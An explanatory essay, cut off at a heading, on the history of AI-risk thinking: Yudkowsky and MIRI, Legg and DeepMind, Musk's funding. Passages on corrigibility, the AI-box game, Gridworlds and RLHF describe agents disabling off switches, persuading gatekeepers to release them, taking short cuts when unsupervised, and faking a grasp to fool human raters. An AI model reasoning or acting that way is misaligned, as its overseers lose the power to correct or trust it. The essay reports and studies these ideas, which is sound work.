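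The idea mattered because the word "goal" makes us picture someone who wants things, and who might notice that a goal is foolish or wonder what the programmers really meant. We don't expect a physical process to do that. If intelligence is such a process, it will steer towards whatever outcome its design picks out, however pointless.

With this in mind, Yudkowsky looked again at his 1997 AI design. He thought that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this outcome for a machine that gathers resources but has no worthwhile goal to use them for.

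Late in 2002, Yudkowsky concluded that he had to say "I'm not ready" and stop planning to write code, as he recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He had often heard other AI researchers argue that if they delayed their work for safety, less careful people would build AI first, and he had used the argument himself. He now thought it was useless, because even the best available project won't save you if its machine has a fatal flaw.

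Legg disagreed in the comments under that post. He thought anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a small group that insisted on doing it first would lose the race and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness rules out a large share of possible designs from the beginning, so it can't be added to a finished AI as a module. Legg's forecast has held up so far, since MIRI never came close to building an AGI. But even if he was right, winning the race with a dangerous machine would be no safer.

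### When did he change his mind?

MIRI's own history dates the turn to 2000–2003, though some accounts put it in 2005, when the institute started work in Silicon Valley. There may also have been no turn, at least for the institute. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary source, reports that the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

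| Date | Document | Yudkowsky's position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* | Build a superintelligence quickly, because nanotechnology is the danger |
| April 2001 | Notice of the institute's tax-exempt status | The institute studies Friendly AI and has begun to promote it |
| June 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | The future of humanity depends on getting it right |
| May 2004 | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | A proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at |

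These documents show that Yudkowsky's turn came before 2005. By the time the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, he had been writing about Friendly AI for about four years. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) called his proposal an update to an existing theory.

The purpose stated on the Singularity Institute's tax forms doesn't show that Yudkowsky had safety in mind when he founded it in July 2000. American charities report on a year after it ends, so the institute probably completed its form for 2000 in 2001 or later. The stated purpose fits what the institute was doing by then. The Foresight Institute's notice of April 2001, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, describes it as "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI".

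MIRI's dates are therefore right, but they cover two separate steps. Yudkowsky had begun serious work on Friendly AI by the spring of 2001, within a year of founding the institute. He did not accept until late 2002 that his original plan would have been fatal. The 2002 date depends on his memory, and he admitted in 2008 that he wasn't sure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year".

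### The warning of 2008

Yudkowsky made his case to academic readers in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He had contributed the chapter around 2005.

Much of the chapter is about errors in how people imagine AI. One example, the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", is to conclude that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build them. The machine would also need a motive to build them. Yudkowsky thought people often make this mistake in both cheerful and gloomy forecasts, assuming that a machine will do something because it can.

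He also distinguished philosophical failure, in which designers aim at the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which they aim at the right thing but build something else. He took one example from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who had proposed that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence with that aim might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

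*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes Hibbard's reply that a machine better than humans at recognising expressions would never be fooled by such pictures. Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". He was right that a good recogniser can tell a person from a picture. But the machine learns from examples, and among ordinary photographs "a happy human" and "a shape like a smile" may pick out the same images every time. The two categories differ only in cases that nobody thought to include, and a machine that gains by finding smile-like shapes has a strong incentive to look for those cases. To train the error away, its makers would have to think of the cases before the machine finds them.

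Yudkowsky sorted the possible remedies by how many people would have to cooperate. He thought that plans that fail if even one group defects were unworkable, and that plans that need a majority, such as passing a law, might work over decades. He had the most hope for a small group with enough talent and money to solve the problem on its own, and his institute was trying to be that group.

### What the institute did

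In its early years the institute mostly looked for people and money. It started a programming language called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. Yudkowsky also played a game to test whether people could safely keep a dangerous AI locked up and only talk to it. He played the AI, another person played the gatekeeper, and they exchanged typed messages. The gatekeeper let him out in all three games that the MIRI timeline records from 2002 and 2005. He later said he had lost two further games, and he has never published what he typed, so these experiments show only that some people can persuade some gatekeepers to let them out.

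Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, became the institute's most important early donor. From December 2005 to February 2006 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. He also helped pay for the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference from 2006 to 2012. DeepMind's founders made the contact there that led to their first funding. By 2011 the Summit drew about 1,000 people, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The Summits were only partly about danger, as speakers also covered robotics, regenerative medicine and devices that connect brains to computers. In 2011 the institute was still small and worked from four apartments in Berkeley. It sold the conference and its own name to Singularity University at the end of 2012.

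Yudkowsky's blog posts probably had more effect. He started writing them in 2006, first on the blog he shared with Hanson, and their popularity led to LessWrong, a community website, in 2009. Most deal with how to reason well. He had come to see his 1997 error as a failure of reasoning, because he had been skilled at refuting other people's arguments but had never applied that skill to his own. He also hoped to recruit people, and had planned a book on rationality for that purpose as early as 2003. Many people who later worked on AI safety first read about it on LessWrong, though critics complain that he also drew talented people into building AI.

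In 2013 the institute became MIRI and turned to mathematics. Yudkowsky gave the reason that October in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem on its own and he didn't expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it". MIRI held workshops and paid for groups elsewhere to run their own. Its researchers wanted to work out how an ideal agent should think before anyone tried to build one. For example, they asked how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove. In 2016 they produced a well-regarded answer called logical induction.

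### Corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or shut it down and doesn't try to manipulate them. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong examined the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), two years before the off-switch game described earlier.

The agent in the earlier example had 100 points to earn and a 10% chance of being shut down, so it expected 98 points if it disabled its off switch and 90 if it didn't. An obvious remedy is to give it points for being shut down. If it gets fewer than 80, it still does better to disable the switch. If it gets 150, it does better to switch itself off, or to frighten its owner into doing so.

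A bonus of exactly 100 points works. The agent then gets 100 points whether or not anyone shuts it down, and would only lose 2 points by disabling the switch. More generally, to make the agent indifferent to shutdown, the bonus has to equal *E[U₁ | no shutdown] − E[U₂ | shutdown]*, where *U₁* is what the agent values while it works and *U₂* is what it values after the order to stop.

Indifference causes a new problem. Suppose the wire to the off switch breaks, and mending it would lose the agent 1 point. If the agent leaves the wire alone, nobody can shut it down and it earns 100. If it mends the wire, its expected score is 99. It therefore leaves the switch broken. For the same reason, it won't put a switch in any other machine it designs, which is a serious defect if we expect machines to design their successors. The four researchers showed why several natural proposals fail and concluded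 that they had no complete solution.

### What critics say of the research

The corrigibility paper is typical of MIRI's work in that it states a real problem precisely but doesn't solve it. Critics have mostly complained that the work had too little to do with actual AI systems. MIRI studied idealised agents with explicit goals, but companies were by then training neural networks, whose goals, if they have any, nobody writes down. Hanson's warning about studying designs that nobody builds seems to apply.

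In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a departing member of the community made a related complaint about method, arguing that people reduce their uncertainty by building models and testing them, and that LessWrong neglected this. MIRI's researchers could answer that nobody can safely run the most important experiment, which is testing a superintelligence. But they could still have tested some of their ideas on weaker systems. MIRI's work became harder for outsiders to judge after 2018, when it stopped publishing most of its research by default.

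*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes Yudkowsky's forecasts, listing a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction from each stage of his career, but grants that he developed many of the first arguments about AI risk. The 2000 plan supports this criticism, since no nanotechnological war has threatened humanity and nobody had a seed AI by 2010. His record should make us trust his confidence less, but it doesn't refute arguments that other people can check.

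A commenter on *Eliezer Yudkowsky is frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong* called Yudkowsky's and Soares's certainty about doom "genuinely crazy". But the commenter was impressed that two people with no formal training in philosophy had written a paper that an expert referee thought worth revising for a journal.

MIRI had more money than ever before at about the time its leaders gave up on its plan. Open Philanthropy had reservations about the research, but it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017, about $2.1 million in 2019 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency in 2021.

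### From research to a call for a halt

In 2017 MIRI's leaders looked at how quickly AI was improving and how much companies were spending on it, and began to worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They added a more practical line of research that needed engineers. By 2020, by MIRI's own account, progress was still slow both there and in the rest of the field. The problem had turned out harder than the leaders hoped, and they doubted that any of the existing work would succeed in time.

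Yudkowsky went public with his pessimism in 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster. After ChatGPT made extinction from AI a common topic of conversation, MIRI put much of its effort into addressing the public. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should stop all large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. These measures were much stricter than the laws he had been thinking about how to get round in 2000.

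He and Soares, MIRI's president, set out this position most fully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its central claim is that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system's answers score well, but nobody can read a goal from those numbers or write one into them. Training selects for good behaviour and may produce motives that only happened to accompany that behaviour during training. Natural selection similarly favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet we now use contraception, and we satisfy the taste for sugar it gave us with sweeteners that contain no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's motives to lead it away from what it was trained to do in the same way, once it is powerful enough to have new options.

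This argument supplies the step that the orthogonality thesis leaves out, a reason to think that a superintelligence would have bad goals. The other main step is that humanity gets only one attempt. Developers can test and correct a weak system, but Yudkowsky and Soares think those tests won't show what a system will do once it is too strong to correct.

Reviewers were divided. David Shariatmadari, in the *Guardian*, found the book's argument clear but its conclusion hard to accept. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, regarded superintelligence as a fantasy that distracts people from the harm AI companies already do. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the risk seriously, thought the comparison with evolution was weak because developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect and test their systems and change the training. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the claim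 about a single attempt depends on a sudden leap in capability, an idea that Yudkowsky had defended at length against Hanson but that the book barely defends. Her objection seems the most serious, because if systems improve in small steps, developers may see each kind of failure while it is still survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that even a gradual rise must at some point pass the level at which humans can no longer correct a mistake. How much developers will have learned by then is uncertain, and the book's title does not reflect that uncertainty.

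MIRI now says that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency", and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until somebody solves alignment. In 2025 its team working on how governments could do this proposed research on an "Off Switch" for AI development and drafted an international agreement against building superintelligence prematurely. Yudkowsky has suggested that people could use the pause to make themselves more intelligent. He already wanted research on that in December 2002, but thought it would take at least $100 million a year to get started.

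A halt of this kind closely resembles the plans that Yudkowsky called unworkable in 2008, since a single country or company that carried on could defeat it. It is less hopeless now because training a leading model takes specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to monitor even small collections of advanced chips. A treaty to enforce the halt would still need the agreement of the United States and China, and it would have to last until alignment was solved.

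## What did Legg fear, and why did he help to found DeepMind?

Legg had recently finished a doctorate on what an AGI might be when he told Yudkowsky in 2008 that nobody could make one safe without a concrete design to work on. According to a profile in TIME, he was working as a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He took this seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a PhD at an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had worked out a mathematical theory of the ideal intelligent agent.

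### A measure of intelligence for any machine

Anyone who wanted to study superintelligence first had to define intelligence in a way that applied to machines. IQ doesn't, because it ranks people against other people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed the definitions that psychologists had proposed into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

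To make this exact, they pictured an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and gets $1 if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter thought that almost any game, puzzle or test would fit this pattern. They defined an agent's universal intelligence as

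*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history |
| *μ* | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history |
| *E* | All environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
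| *V(π, μ)* | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
| *K(μ)* | The environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| *2^(−K(μ))* | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| *Υ(π)* | The agent's universal intelligence |

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated formula, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. We think the person who answers 10 is more intelligent,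 and agents that reason the same way score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a complex one of 10. A specialist that earns 0 in the simple one and the maximum of 1 in the complex one scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A generalist that earns 0.5 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.063, more than sixty times as much. Legg and Hutter gave IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low rating for this reason. A crude program that only remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it can learn a little about almost anything. A program that remembers more, or plans further ahead, would score higher still.

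AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives each one a probability based on its simplicity and on what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation.

Legg could treat superintelligence as a technical subject because the measure has no ceiling at the human level. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for our own senses. The scale runs from random behaviour up to AIXI, so a researcher can prove theorems about machines far more capable than any that exist. The measure also separates ability from purpose. The environment determines what earns a reward, so a high score means that an agent is good at getting what it is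 after, but not that you would want it to succeed. Bostrom later defined intelligence in much the same way when he argued that it can be combined with almost any goal.

The measure has serious faults as a practical test. No program can compute *K* exactly, so we can only approximate an agent's score. Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype test this way in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and tried it on several learning programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. The weights matter a great deal, since swapping them in the example above would make the specialist beat the generalist by nearly ten to one.

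The length of a program also depends on the language you write it in. Legg and Hutter expected this to make little difference for any reasonable choice of language. In 2015, however, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that an AIXI designed around one language can score close to the bottom when measured with another. So the measure doesn't give a single objective ranking of machines. Legg could still use it to argue that intelligence far above ours is a coherent idea that people can study before anyone builds it.

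### What the thesis said about danger

Legg's 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, describes superintelligence as close to taboo among AI researchers, who assured the public that the cleverest computer was perhaps as smart as an ant. Legg wanted to show that the topic was important and that scientists could study it, even if only in theory for the time being.

Most of his final chapter is about whether such machines are possible. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, but a computer can be larger and use more power. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 75 metres a second, and along the wires of a chip about four million times faster. Legg estimated the brain's computing power at roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, each carrying up to about 100 signals a second. The fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10¹⁵. If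 his estimate was a hundred times too low, he thought, that would delay sufficiently powerful computers by about ten years. He acknowledged that people with enough computing power would still have to work out how to build an intelligent machine.

Legg argued that nobody could rule out success, and that the consequences would be so immense that even a small probability was reason enough to start thinking about them.

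Legg ended the thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power because, by his definition of intelligence, it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He added that careful preparation might avert disaster and even bring unprecedented prosperity. The thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute.

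The measure could also help people build the kind of machine Legg was warning about. He suggested that somebody could breed an intelligent program by artificial evolution, using universal intelligence to decide which candidates survived. The candidates would start on trivial problems and move on to harder ones without losing the ability to solve the easy ones.

### The interview of 2011

Legg gave his fullest early account of the risk in June 2011, when LessWrong published his answers to its questions for AI researchers. He had already co-founded DeepMind. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster delayed progress.

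When Legg was asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, he said it depended on the time allowed. He thought humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part. For extinction within a year or so of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Because the question was about badly done AI, he may have meant the chance of extinction if the work went wrong, though people sometimes quote the range as his estimate of the overall chance of doom. He thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely, because a machine that decided to get rid of us would probably do it efficiently.

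Legg nevertheless called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that a machine would rapidly improve itself. He expected the people who understood the first human-level AI to scale it up well beyond human ability, and thought the machine would probably take over the work of improving itself only after that. He said "we just don't know" whether it would then improve very fast or get almost nothing from extra computing power.

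Legg thought the world should spend much more on reducing the risk, but he saw the main obstacle as cultural. Few researchers expected human-level AI in their lifetimes, so serious study of its dangers would stay on the fringe until that changed. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, large companies and governments might be secretly panicking, which could lead to an arms race.

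### Which should come first?

The interviewer asked whether someone should work out how to make AI provably friendly before anyone tried to solve AGI, which was Yudkowsky's position. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he didn't see how they could make it safe. He thought theorists could usefully consider some questions in advance, but he expected purely abstract analysis to be "very shaky".

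There is also a good reason for Yudkowsky's order of work. If you discover that your approach is unsafe only after it works, you will be under great pressure to use it anyway. The two views lead to very different organisations. Yudkowsky's institute needed mathematicians and a great deal of patience, while Legg's approach needed a laboratory that could find out how AGI would work.

One reader of the interview objected that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it, since researchers could map out the possible designs, check which are safe and only then explore them. That's right in principle, but doing so is much harder with neural networks, because nobody can predict in detail what a large one will do before training it. Legg's approach has looked better in one respect, since the safety methods that companies now use came from work on real learning systems, and MIRI's theory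 has had little influence on how companies train their models. But his approach is safe only if the people who learn how to build AGI have time to make it safe before anyone uses it. Legg had just said that he feared an arms race, which would take that time away.

### The founding of DeepMind

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were postdoctoral researchers. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and run a video-game studio before he turned to neuroscience. They founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist whom Hassabis had known since his youth. They planned to develop AGI and then use it to solve humanity's other problems.

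Few investors would have taken that seriously in 2010, so the founders looked for one who already did. According to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to his institute's main donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested $1.85 million for a quarter of the company, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026), which implies a valuation of $7.4 million.

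Accounts differ over how the founders won Thiel over. Hassabis has often credited himself. He knew he would have only a minute or so with Thiel at a party at Thiel's house, so he talked about chess, which Thiel also played, and got a proper meeting the next day. Observer reports the investment without mentioning an introduction. Hassabis's story is compatible with Yudkowsky's having introduced the founders to Thiel. Despite his warnings, Yudkowsky helped a company that meant to build AGI get started, though DeepMind might have found money elsewhere without him.

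Mallaby suggests that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because the idea was so unfashionable, and that by late 2012 he would not invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The founders sold it to Google in 2014, partly because they needed money.

Of the three founders, only Legg had come to AGI through the circle around Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of that crowd, though he shared the view that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence. If the best people all joined one careful project, there would be nobody left to race against. That would have addressed Legg's fear of an arms race, as long as nobody started a serious rival.

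Fear of AGI seems to have been only part of why Legg helped to found DeepMind. He told TIME that an extremely capable and ethical system could help with many of the world's problems, and he had expected since before his PhD that AGI would arrive in his lifetime. Founding a laboratory to build AGI is reasonable if you think that it is coming anyway, that it could be wonderful, and that nobody can make it safe without understanding how it works. The decision is much harder to defend if you doubt that AGI is coming anyway.

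Legg used to bring up AGI and its risks in job interviews to see how applicants reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that talking to him had made her worry about her children's future.

DeepMind's first well-known result also resembles a milestone Legg had described in the 2011 interview. Asked what would indicate that human-level AI was within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and carry its understanding from one to another. In 2013 DeepMind showed a program that learned seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The program met only part of his description, because it had to learn each game from scratch.

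### Learning what people want

The Atari program had a score to maximise, but most tasks we want machines to do don't come with one. In 2017 Legg worked on this problem with Leike, who had by then joined DeepMind, and with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, among others. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describes a way to teach a machine a task that nobody has written down as a formula.

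The agent begins by acting more or less at random. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. The agent then trains to earn a high score from the reward model, and the person compares clips of its new behaviour. If the model gives two clips the scores *R₁* and *R₂*, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

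*P = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))*

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. When the model gave the person's actual choice a low probability, the training adjusts its scores. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Across the experiments, people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. Results on Atari games were mixed, but in a racing game the agent did better with human feedback than with the game's own score, apparently because people gave it credit for progress that the score ignored.

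This partly solves Wiener's problem, because the factory owner could have objected as the bottles piled up. But the agent learns to do whatever its human judge approves of, and the judge can be mistaken. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. People will reward tricks they can't see, and they will see fewer of them as machines become more capable than they are. Companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into helpful chatbots, so this is probably the most influential research Legg has co-authored.

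### Tests for unsafe behaviour

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, also from 2017, Leike, Legg and six colleagues turned several of the early advocates' worries into small computer games. The agent moves around a grid and collects a reward that it can see. The researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what they actually wanted.

In one of the eight games, the agent must cross a square where it may be switched off before it reaches the goal, but it can make a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. In another, the agent earns a reward for watering tomatoes but can also step on a square that makes every tomato look watered. A third tests whether the agent takes a forbidden short cut when its supervisor is absent. Others test whether it avoids needless damage, or copes when its surroundings differ from those it trained in.

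The researchers tried two of the leading learning algorithms of the time, and neither solved the games satisfactorily. Some of the games could be called unfair, since no agent can be expected to maximise a score it never sees. The researchers replied that designers in real life will also leave something out of the reward, so they need agents that behave acceptably anyway. The games showed that ordinary training doesn't remove these faults, and they gave researchers a simple way to compare remedies. But an agent in a tiny grid has no concept of a supervisor or an off switch, and the games couldn't show how a much more intelligent machine would behave.

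### The plan of 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah, Legg and 28 other DeepMind researchers, is a plan for a whole laboratory. It assumes that developers will keep using roughly the same methods as today, that AI will not stop at the human level, and that progress will be fairly continuous, with no sudden huge leaps. It says that very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030.

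The plan sorts the dangers into four kinds. Misuse is when a person uses the AI to do harm. Misalignment is when the AI knowingly does harm its developers did not intend. Mistakes are harms neither the user nor the AI meant to cause. Structural risks come from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, developers should find out which systems have dangerous abilities, then control who can use them and protect them from theft.

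It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the system well. This becomes difficult when people can no longer judge the system's work, so the researchers want AI to help people judge it. For example, two copies of a system might argue for and against an answer, and a human judge may find it easier to spot a flaw that one of them has pointed out. The second is to assume that training may have failed and treat the AI rather like an untrustworthy employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

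This plan is much more practical than anything Yudkowsky's institute produced, and it directly addresses the trick of the robot's hand. But it is still a research agenda, and several of its methods have not yet been shown to work on systems more capable than their supervisors. It also relies heavily on AI progress being continuous, which would let developers test each method on a slightly weaker system first, so it is unlikely to persuade Yudkowsky and Soares.

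### Optimism with a date attached

Legg is far more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In 2023 he told TIME he saw a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have worked out how to make powerful AI behave as its creators intend, and said the answer might look obvious in hindsight. He argued that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists had failed to update their views. This argument doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main worry, which is whether a machine that understands human values will act on them.

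Legg forecast a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2028 and a 30% chance that safety will still be unsolved by then. If the two are independent, there is a 15% chance of having AGI without knowing how to control it. They may not be independent, since DeepMind works on both, and the first AGI might be too weak to cause a catastrophe. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that the enormous risks Legg acknowledges justify halting development.

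In January 2026, Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028, this time of "minimal AGI", which Observer describes as AI that can handle standard human cognitive tasks. That may be an easier target than the human-level AI he forecast in 2011. In *Google DeepMind*, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports that he wanted to hire a "Chief AGI Economist" to study how wealth and power might be distributed once AGI exists.

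On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI, with Legg as managing editor. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reports that the institute aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public. In its opening essay, Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika say that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but that the gaps should close soon. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, notes that they list loss of control over self-improving systems among the dangers.

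Legg told the *Financial Times* the same day that AI's capabilities must not outrun the controls on it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He thought it was too early to say that anyone had achieved AGI. Amodei, who was his co-author in 2017 and now heads Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow the release of its most advanced models without pausing. A slowdown among rivals is an obvious remedy for the arms race that Legg feared in 2011, but he called the idea only "interesting directionally" and "worth considering".

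## Why did Musk pay for safety research and help to found OpenAI?

Musk seems to have started worrying about AI because of DeepMind's Hassabis. They met in 2012 at a conference run by Thiel's investment fund and later had lunch at Musk's rocket factory, where Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars so that human consciousness would survive a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, tell much the same story, but in their version Hassabis adds that Mars is no refuge if superintelligent machines can follow us there.

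Both accounts appeared about a decade later, but Musk gave the same motive at the time. The Register (2014) quotes him telling CNBC that June that he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" in AI. His small stake in DeepMind let him do that, but it didn't let him decide who bought the company. A few weeks after the conversation with Hassabis, Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and at the end of 2013 he heard that Google planned to buy it. Isaacson writes that Musk and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise enough money to stop the deal, and that they spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from a closet at a Los Angeles party. Musk argued that AI's future "should not be controlled by Larry". Google bought the company anyway. If the quotation about Page is accurate, Musk was worrying about who would own AI before he gave any of his well-known warnings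 about it.

### The warnings of 2014

On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes his hope that humans are not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is not needed after that. Musk also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, another book on the dangers of AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

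That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". CSER, the Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, reported that he compared building AI to summoning a demon while wrongly feeling sure that a pentagram and holy water will control it. Musk added that he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight, perhaps international.

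Musk added no new argument in these remarks, but they reached far more people than Bostrom could have reached alone. The demon illustrates overconfidence well, but it is a poor image of the machine Bostrom had described because that machine could do harm without malice. Musk spoke only about what a machine might do to us, and didn't mention Google or who would own it.

### The gift of January 2015

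Musk, who was already an adviser to CSER, took part in a Future of Life Institute conference on the future of AI (CSER, 2015). On 15 January, the institute announced his $10 million gift to a global programme "aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity" (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the money went to 37 research projects.

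Musk donated to AI safety research just after many AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for it. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them.

The gift is good evidence that Musk really did fear a catastrophe. It gave him no control over any AI system, and anyone, including Google, can use published research on making AI systems do what we want. Funding that research would have been an odd choice if he only wanted to keep Page from controlling AI.

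### Two fears that recommend different things

Musk has given two reasons for getting involved. The first is that AI could kill everyone, no matter who builds it. The second is that AI that does exactly what its owner wants could give one company or person power over everyone else.

Someone can easily fear both a tyrant with AGI and a fatal accident, but spreading AGI widely reduces the first risk only by increasing the second. Suppose that each project to build AGI has a 2% chance of making a mistake that kills everyone. With ten independent projects, the risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. To prefer ten projects on both grounds, you have to believe that the other nine could stop the tenth one's machine before it did much harm.

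### Altman's proposal

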